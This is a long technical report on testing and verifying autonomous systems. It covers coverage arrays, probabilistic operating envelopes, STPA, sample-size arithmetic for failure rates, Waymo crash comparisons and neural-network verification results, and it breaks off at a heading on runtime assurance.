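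Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. The table has dusk with thick smoke (run 9), dusk over collapsed buildings (run 7) and thick smoke over collapsed buildings (run 3), but no flight combines all three, as could easily happen on the first evening after an earthquake. The nine runs include only 36 of the 108 possible triples of levels.

To cover all the triples, the team needs 27 flights, one for each combination of light, smoke and ground. To choose the satellite signal for each flight, the team numbers the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2 in the order listed above, adds the numbers for light, smoke and ground, and divides by three. The remainder is the number of the signal level. Dusk, thick smoke and collapsed buildings give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which leaves no remainder, so that flight has a clear signal. The rule also covers triples that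 include the signal, because the signal level and the levels of any two other factors determine the level of the remaining one. But the drone never flies at dusk, in thick smoke, over collapsed buildings with a reflected signal. One extra flight would add that case, but covering every combination of all four factors takes the full 81.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a typical fault. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies that found more than 90 per cent of software failures by testing two-way to four-way combinations. This supports testing combinations more than it supports stopping at pairs. The studies also concern software in general, where a given bug usually appears whenever its trigger does. A learned detector may find a person in smoke on one pass and miss the same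 person on the next, so a single successful flight can be luck. The 2019 paper recommends covering arrays for testing learned object detectors too, though it notes that testers typically use them to supplement other methods, such as random sampling. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) acknowledges that researchers have disputed the use of combinatorial coverage for neural networks.

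Testing all 81 combinations would still leave gaps. The drone might fail at a smoke density between two test levels, or when smoke thickens mid-flight. The plan also omits dust, rain and power lines because nobody listed them as conditions to test.

### Assigning probabilities to the conditions

The nine-run plan includes thick smoke in three flights, whether thick smoke occurs in a third of real searches or in one out of fifty. So if the drone succeeds in seven of the nine flights, the fire service cannot conclude that it will succeed in about 78 per cent of real searches.

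Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Testing it on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will give an accuracy of 94 per cent on average, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs will give 86. Even if both tests are done carefully, neither figure is right for Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs and the program would score 90.7 per cent. A claim that a system is "90 per cent accurate" has no definite meaning unless the mix of cases is specified. To support such a claim, testers must either draw their cases in the right proportions or know those proportions well enough to weight the results.

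An operating envelope needs a probability for every combination of conditions. Multiplying the separate frequencies works only when the factors are independent, and many are not. If it snows on 10 per cent of days and 60 per cent of days are warm, multiplying gives a figure of 6 per cent for days that are both snowy and warm, although snow rarely falls on warm days. The usual way to represent dependence is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a table of probabilities for every setting of the factors that influence it. Engineers would have to fill in these tables by hand and revise them whenever somebody splits a setting in two. Wiesbrock considers this unworkable for anything as complicated as a railway.

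His alternative, developed from an idea in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), requires less of engineers. They first write an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in the environment, with their properties and relations. For each property, they record only how often each level occurs overall, using figures from a weather service or a railway institute. Then they describe the dependencies in simple terms, such as that it doesn't snow when it is warm, that temperature rises towards midday and falls again, and that high-speed lines have gentler curves than urban ones.

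An algorithm calculates the remaining frequencies. For snow and warmth, this is easy to do by hand. All the snowy days must be cold, so 10 per cent of days are cold and snowy, 30 per cent are cold without snow, and 60 per cent are warm without snow. This rules out warm, snowy days without changing the overall frequencies of snow and warmth.

For a looser dependency, the engineer draws a curve *F*(*t*) that gives the typical temperature at each time of day *t*. The algorithm then chooses the joint probabilities *p*(*T*, *t*) that make the total

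Σ *p*(*T*, *t*) × |*T* − *F*(*t*)|

as small as possible, while keeping the overall frequency of each temperature *T* and each time *t* as given. It places as much probability as it can near the curve without changing how often it is hot or how often it is noon. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it has the same form as finding the cheapest way to move goods from warehouses to shops. A noise setting loosens the fit so that, for example, fog can still occasionally occur at midday. The results together form a Bayesian network, from which a computer can draw test cases in realistic proportions. A draw might specify a "fast" train, and the computer would then pick an exact speed from the range that "fast" stands for.

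Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway with signals, road crossings, stations and weather. The demonstration shows that building such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that the model matches a real railway, because many of its frequencies are set equal. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough probability models gave much better results than combinatorial selection, but a detailed comparison on a concrete AI system is still to come.

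Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) raise a more basic objection to this approach in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses paper. They argue that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems because the relevant probabilities are likely to be unknown, even without an adversary. The things to be sampled, in their account, include the machine's internal states and memory as well as the weather and the ground.

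The objection is weakest for a train that runs on mapped track through a country with decades of weather records. It is stronger for an earthquake search, because large earthquakes are rare and each damages a different kind of town. It is strongest in war, where an enemy who learns that a drone fails in smoke will use smoke against it. A military tester can still calculate results for several assumed mixes of conditions and report how much they differ, but should not present any one result as the success rate to expect in combat.

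The nine-run table is still useful alongside probabilities. If a dangerous combination occurs in one search in a thousand, a representative sample of 100 flights will probably not contain it. A team that wants to find faults should deliberately arrange flights with such rare combinations, and keep them separate from the random flights it uses to estimate a success rate.

### Finding conditions that the list leaves out

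Covering arrays and probability models include only the factors someone has already thought of. Hazard analysis can find others because it starts from the harm and works backwards. The Department of Defense recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control. Such a failure can happen even when no part has broken.

An analyst using STPA first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe: if it isn't given, if it is given when it shouldn't be, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for circumstances that would cause each unsafe command.

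For the search drone, one loss is a survivor who dies because nobody looked in the right place. A hazard that leads to this loss is a crew that believes a street has been searched when it hasn't. In the diagram, the crew can interrupt the route planner to inspect an alarm and then tell it to resume. "Resume" is unsafe if the planner picks up the route in the wrong place. This could happen if the planner tracks its position in the search pattern by elapsed time. After a three-minute detour, it would continue three minutes further along the route, and the map would show the skipped street as searched, even though the camera, detector and motors had all worked properly. The cause is an interruption, which is not one of the existing factors (light, smoke, ground and signal). The team can add it as a fifth factor with three levels (none, short and long) and put a dummy in the street that the drone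 might skip.

The department summarises a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews and was about to begin flight tests. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The earlier reviews appear to have missed a good deal, though these figures do not show how many of the issues would have caused an accident. STPA also depends heavily on the people doing it, and does not by itself estimate how likely a hazard is.

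### Signs of a badly drawn envelope

A developer may be right each time they blame a failure on conditions "outside the envelope", yet the envelope may still be wrong for the mission. Suppose the drone succeeds in 32 of 40 trial searches, or 80 per cent. In five of the eight failures the smoke was thicker than the specification allows, so the developer excludes those flights. The success rate rises to 32 out of 35, or 91 per cent, although the drone has not changed. If the trials resembled real searches, crews will meet smoke that thick in at least one search in eight.

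To prevent this, the fire service can fix the limits before the trials, measure the conditions on every flight and publish the excluded flights beside the rest. Excluding flights by their measured conditions removes any successes in thick smoke as well as the failures. A developer who looked only at failures would keep those successes. Crews must also be able to recognise the limits. A limit of "visibility above 100 metres" does not protect anyone if the firefighters in the van cannot measure visibility where the drone is flying.

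When an envelope omits a condition, it can be hard to say what kind of failure occurred. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two crashes in which Tesla cars in Autopilot mode ran into stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour. Investigations were still under way when they wrote, and they could not say whether the cause was faulty hardware, a software defect or a deliberate design choice. A clear statement of whether the system was supposed to handle a stationary vehicle at that speed would have settled whether the cars were working as specified, though not what caused the crashes.

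An envelope can also become wrong after the tests, when users put the system to new uses. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out how to do it with the same bomb. The department expects users to push autonomous systems beyond their intended uses in similar ways. A surveillance aircraft that was built for a minor conflict and depends on satellite navigation might have to fly where an enemy jams the signal, and a ground vehicle designed for marked American roads might be sent to Britain or onto unmarked tracks. The aircrews could adapt because people were aiming the bomb, but with an autonomous system, testers have to establish whether the software can handle the change.

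A fire service with a good earthquake drone will eventually send it to a flood. The camera and motors may need little new testing, but people standing in cold water give off less heat than people on dry rubble, and the water carries them away from their reported positions. If the service logs the conditions of every search and compares them with the written list of conditions the drone must handle, it can notice the change after the first flood and test the new factors.

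## Working out how much test evidence is needed

The nine-flight plan for the search drone can expose faults, but nine successful flights are weak evidence of how often the drone will fail in real searches. Before the fire service can claim that failures are rare, it has to choose the highest failure rate it will tolerate and how strong the evidence must be that the true rate is lower. Those two choices determine how many flights it needs.

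### Tests that allow few failures or none

Let *p* be the drone's chance of failing a mission, whether by crashing or by marking a street as searched when it wasn't. If missions are independent of each other, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the service wants 99 per cent of missions to succeed. A drone right at the limit has *p* = 0.01, and the test should be long enough that such a drone gets through it without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

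(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the team needs 299 flights without a failure, which takes five months at two flights a day. For small *p*, the number of flights needed is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

Engineers call this a test at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a drone at or beyond the limit would fail it at least 95 times in 100. A drone that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the drone was to be good before the test.

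The failure-free test is hard on good drones. One that succeeds on 99.5 per cent of missions beats the requirement, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. The team can improve those odds by allowing a few failures and flying more. If it allows *k* failures, it needs the smallest *n* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*,

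where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* flights fail.

| Failures allowed | Flights needed | Chance that a 99.5% drone passes | Chance that a 99.9% drone passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A developer whose drone is only slightly better than the requirement therefore faces a long test or a high risk of failing. Each claim also needs its own flights. If the service wants 99 per cent success in thick smoke as well as overall, it needs at least 299 flights in thick smoke.

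### The RAND mileage estimates

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to roads. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If each mile is a trial, *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and 3/*p* is about 275 million miles without a death. When the report came out, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million.

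That distance would show only that the death rate was no higher than the human one. Estimating the rate closely requires enough deaths to narrow the margin of error. After *x* deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate to either side. An interval of 20 per cent either side requires 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than the human one.

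Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, and recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. They considered even these distances optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week when Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. By December 2025 Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*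 (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million. At roughly 200 million miles a year, Waymo would still need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's mileage allows a comparison with human drivers that was impossible in 2016. It does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because the company gathered most of it while carrying passengers, after the decision to release.

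On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. Its own crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes it also corrects for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. The benefit varies by type of crash:

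| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

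The published rates imply that Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 per cent Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Three could also be an undercount, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

The methods behind these figures went through peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, but Waymo's own staff wrote much of that research. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) released an independent check, the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the written accounts of 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would certainly or possibly have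 reported 22 per cent of them to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Teoh and colleagues also explain why front-to-rear crashes fell least in Waymo's figures. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind at 0.09 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.37), but other drivers hit them from behind at 0.60 times the human rate (0.35 to 1.03), an interval that includes 1, or no difference. The ratio for cyclist crashes was 1.19, but it was based on only three crashes and had an interval of 0.38 to 3.69.

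The two analyses both find a reduction in injury crashes of just over 80 per cent, but they use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards busier streets and corrects it for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues do neither and cover the whole urban area. They also leave out Waymo's minor injury crashes that people would not normally report, so their crash rate for Waymo is lower too. Comparing Waymo's crash rate from one analysis with the human benchmark from the other would therefore be misleading.

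The evidence on deaths is weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. The human rate in their data is about 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than people would expect 1.1 over that distance and would still have none about one time in three. Over 271 million miles, the same rate predicts about six. One fatal crash or none would then be hard to attribute to luck, but three would not settle whether the fleet was safer than people. Six is probably too high, because the human rate includes more driving on fast roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it counts them only together with injuries. A large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but nobody can yet reliably estimate its size.

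### Disputes over the human benchmark

One reason for Waymo's low injury rate is that its cars often travel empty. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nearly half of Waymo's driverless cars had nobody aboard. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at driverless crashes across all operators that were severe enough to be included in the federal data, and found that 28 per cent involved an injury, against 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

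Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent. The figures of Teoh and colleagues allow another check. If crashes of empty cars had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. That is 0.58 per million miles, still a third of the human rate.

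Another criticism is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Koopman argues for comparing robotaxis with a "careful and competent" driver instead, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* Waymo uses a similar standard, an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road, when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. It says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate in the data of Teoh and colleagues, their rate would be about 0.75 per million miles, still higher than Waymo's 0.28. The average is still the right benchmark for estimating how road injuries would change if robotaxis replaced typical driving.

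In New York, robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by the campaign group Open Plans and a Hunter College research programme, therefore compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. It put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times theirs. Waymo objected to the definition of a serious injury and to applying results from one place to another. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis over discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The comparison included only three Waymo crashes, so even with sound data an interval around 1.5 would have run from about 0.3 to at least 4.4. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers remains reasonable, but Waymo says no public data give those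 drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

None of this applies to other robotaxi companies, which publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as calling the present data system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

### Very low failure rates

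Software engineers were making Kalra and Paddock's argument by 1993, in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both papers deal with systems such as aircraft flight controls, whose designers aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand.

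Running two separately written programs side by side doesn't remove the need for a long test. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, but Butler and Finelli argued that engineers would have to prove that independence. Two teams can misunderstand the same awkward requirement, so both programs could fail together. A test long enough to rule out rare joint failures is as long as the one the second program was meant to avoid.

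Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean record can promise. Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and nobody had any reason beforehand to prefer one failure rate λ over another. The clean record makes each rate plausible in proportion to e^(−λ*t*), and the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

∫ e^(−2λ*t*) dλ / ∫ e^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/2.

So a thousand hours without failure justify claiming a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. To claim a higher chance, engineers need evidence other than the running time.

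### Counting evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with what the team had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose the search drone is either sound, failing on 0.1 per cent of missions, or has a design fault that makes it fail on 3 per cent. Each success multiplies the odds that it is faulty by 0.97/0.999, or about 0.971. The team wants to continue until the chance of a fault is down to 1 per cent. If no flight fails, the number it needs depends on where it started:

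| Chance of a fault before the test | Failure-free flights needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 82 |
| 50% | 156 |
| 90% | 231 |

A team can save months of flying if it has good grounds for starting with a 10 per cent chance of a fault, such as a careful design review, component tests, and the records of earlier drones built the same way. But if the true figure was 90 per cent, 82 successful flights would still leave about a 45 per cent chance of a fault. The calculation also assumes that a faulty drone fails often enough for the flights to reveal it. If the fault caused failures on 1.1 per cent of missions instead of 3 per cent, the team would need 239 flights instead of 82.

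The same method applies to cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, describes how a researcher and colleagues reworked the RAND problem. The researcher objects to judging a car by its accident-free miles alone, because no developer would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first. The group therefore calculated how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The researcher still found strong claims hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, almost all the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence, and if that evidence is wrong, a few thousand failure-free hours can do little to correct it.

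### When the assumptions fail

The formula that gives 299 flights holds only if each flight is an independent trial. Suppose the team makes ten flights a day for 30 days over the same rubble. Flights on the same day share the weather, the crew and the position of the dummies, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two flights on the same day is 0.2, a standard correction divides the 300 flights by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, leaving the equivalent of about 107 independent flights. If no flight fails, the team can claim roughly 97 per cent success instead of 99. It would learn more from fewer flights a day at more sites.

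Each condition must also occur as often in testing as it does in use. A drone might fail on 0.2 per cent of missions in clear air and 10 per cent in thick smoke. If one mission in ten has thick smoke, the overall failure rate is 1.18 per cent, which is too high, and a test with that mix would pass the drone only about 3 per cent of the time. If the team tests only in clear air, the drone has a 55 per cent chance of passing. Weighting the results, as Wiesbrock does, cannot correct this, because the team has no flights in smoke to weight.

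Waymo's record has similar limits. Its main cities get almost no snow, and its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not motorways. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for location but cannot do so for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not operated.

The third assumption is that the software stays the same. If the developer updates the detector after 200 clean flights, the team needs 99 more if all the old flights still count and 299 more if none do. How many count depends on what the update changed, not on whether it was meant to improve the detector.

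Waymo pools data from all its software versions, arguing that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the service has done, but it can hide a bad release. If a new version drove the last 20 million miles with twice the usual injury rate, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.72 per million miles. Counted separately, that version would have about 27 injury crashes instead of 13, which an analyst would probably notice. For serious injuries, the expected count would rise from about 0.2 to 0.4, which nobody could detect. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment to approve each release.

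### Stopping a test early

A failure-free test can stop at the first failure, because the drone can no longer pass. Continuing under a more lenient plan, though tempting, raises the drone's chance of passing. Suppose a team plans to fly 299 missions, has one failure, and decides to continue to 473, where the table allows one failure. After a second failure, it continues to 628. Each plan on its own would pass a drone at the 99 per cent limit about 5 per cent of the time, but a team that moves from one plan to the next will pass it about 9 per cent of the time.

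Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, lets a team check the results after every flight without this penalty. The team chooses a good failure rate for the drone, say 0.1 per cent of missions, and an unacceptable one, say 1 per cent. After each flight, it divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the good rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because failure is ten times as likely at the unacceptable rate, and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The team rejects the drone if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep the risk of rejecting a good drone and the risk of accepting an unacceptable one at about 5 per cent each.

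With no failures, the drone passes after 326 flights, slightly more than the fixed test requires. A single failure is never enough to bring the ratio to 19, but it raises the number of flights needed to pass to 581. The drone fails the test if it has two failures within the first 185 flights. The saving is greatest with bad drones. A drone that fails on one mission in twenty will have its second failure after 40 flights on average, so the team can send it back to the developer after about three weeks.

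The team has to set the limits and the definition of failure before the first flight. It should also ground the drone after any failure that could hurt somebody, whatever the ratio is. If the developer then changes the software, the ratio goes back to 1 unless the team can justify carrying over the earlier flights.

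## Verifying components and limiting the system while it runs

Flight tests show how often the search drone fails on a sample of missions. For some of its components, engineers can instead prove a claim about every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Where they cannot find a proof, they can add runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor that takes over when a complex controller is about to take the drone outside safe limits. Both methods work best on quantities that engineers can define exactly, such as distance and speed, and worst on the drone's main task, recognising people.

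### What a proof about a neural network establishes

A formal proof about a neural network establishes that, for every input in one stated set, the output stays within another. It doesn't depend on a sample, so it has no confidence level. Suppose a tiny network steadies the drone in wind. It takes the sideways drift *x*, which lies between −2 and 2 metres a second, and calculates a tilt correction *y* in degrees:

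*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the outputs of two neurons. Each neuron passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, a rule called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The team wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.1.

Trying thousands of values of *x* would never produce a tilt above 1, but would leave the values in between untested. Bound propagation, the proof method that needs the least computation, passes the whole range through the network at once. As *x* runs from −2 to 2, *h*₁ stays between 0 and 3 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it pairs the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂, and no single *x* produces both.

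A tighter bound keeps track of *x*. Over this range, *h*₁ never rises above the line 0.75(*x* + 2), and *h*₂ never falls below the line 0.75(*x* − 1). Therefore

*y* ≤ 0.75(*x* + 2) − 0.75(*x* − 1) − 1 = 1.25.

That is still above 1.1, so the tool splits the problem into two branches at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Up to that point, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 2, so *y* is at most 1. Beyond it, *y* = (*x* + 1) − (*x* − 1) − 1 = 1. The claim holds on both branches, so it holds for every *x* in the range. If the team had claimed a limit of 0.9, the tool would have returned a counterexample such as *x* = 1, which anyone can check by running the network.

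A constraint solver gets the same answer by searching for an *x* that makes *y* greater than 1.1. It treats each neuron as either on or off, and for each combination of states, the network reduces to linear equations. Two neurons have four combinations, one of which is impossible here, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as a major challenge for the method.

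### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

An influential early case of neural-network verification involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks to choose turn advisories. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, passes them through 300 neurons and scores five possible advisories. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, presents a solver and uses it to check safety properties of these networks. One such property might be that a network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

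Reluplex solves the linear constraints first and postpones deciding whether each neuron is on or off. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), this means it can often skip many of those decisions. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, but the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Those checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu claims within 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The annual contest has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) recorded 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, while the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 sets.

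The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branching and settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 claims. This is less impressive than it looks, because nearly a third of the claims concern one small type of text classifier, and a deliberately simple tool settled 1,551. The winner's results on five sets of problems show more about its reach (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts):

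| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per claim | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

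The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The tool proved every claim about the largest network, but some of those claims let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but their more complicated arithmetic is harder to bound. The percentages do not show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images, because the people who proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems removed the easy ones.

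The problem closest to the drone's person detector used a simplified object detector that works on 52-by-52-pixel images. For 66 of 72 images, the winner proved that small changes to the image would leave at least one box still marking the same object.

A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the software that produces it. The winner gave one incorrect answer in the main track, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The contest can miss other errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but nobody knows the correct answers, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored the same. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT settled less than a quarter of the claims.

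Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs, so that a separate program can check them. How a tool was made would then matter less. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant, which its developers used for two months. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

### Sets of images that nobody can define

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because every input is a physical quantity. An engineer can turn "directly ahead and closing" into ranges for five numbers, but nobody can do this for "a person in smoke". If the drone's camera has 300,000 pixels, the definition would have to include every combination of pixel values that shows a person through smoke, in any posture and at any distance, and exclude every combination that shows only a smouldering mattress. An engineer who could write that definition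 could use it as the detector instead of training one.

Researchers therefore prove claims about much smaller sets. They usually take a stored image with a known label and let each pixel vary slightly. In the claims about vision transformers, each pixel can change by one step out of 255. In another group of claims in the 2026 contest, a camera in an indoor scene can move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in a microsecond. The winner proved 93 of the 100 claims in this group and refuted six.

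Larger variations are harder to tolerate. The traffic-sign claims let each pixel change by between 1 and 15 units, and no tool proved any of them. Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this tends to make it less accurate. Two networks in the contest were trained to withstand changes of 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They classify about 57 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. Their developers could prove that the label stays correct under every permitted change for only about 35 per cent of the photographs.

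An alternative is to let a second network define the images. In one contest problem, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a camera image of a vehicle. The verifier therefore handles five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the claim to be checked is that this estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The winner settled 20 of the 21 claims, proving 8 and refuting 12.

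For the drone, the five inputs might become smoke density, distance, posture and light. A proof would then cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges. But if the generator never learned to produce images of survivors coated in plaster dust, the proof would not cover them, and the fire service's stored images did not include them either.

A defined set can also contain inputs that never occur. The text classifiers in the contest receive each sentence as 30 numbers. The researchers drew a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rephrasings, then asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. In 662 of 1,080 cases, the winner found a point in the box where the answer changes, but that point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

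### How runtime assurance limits a system

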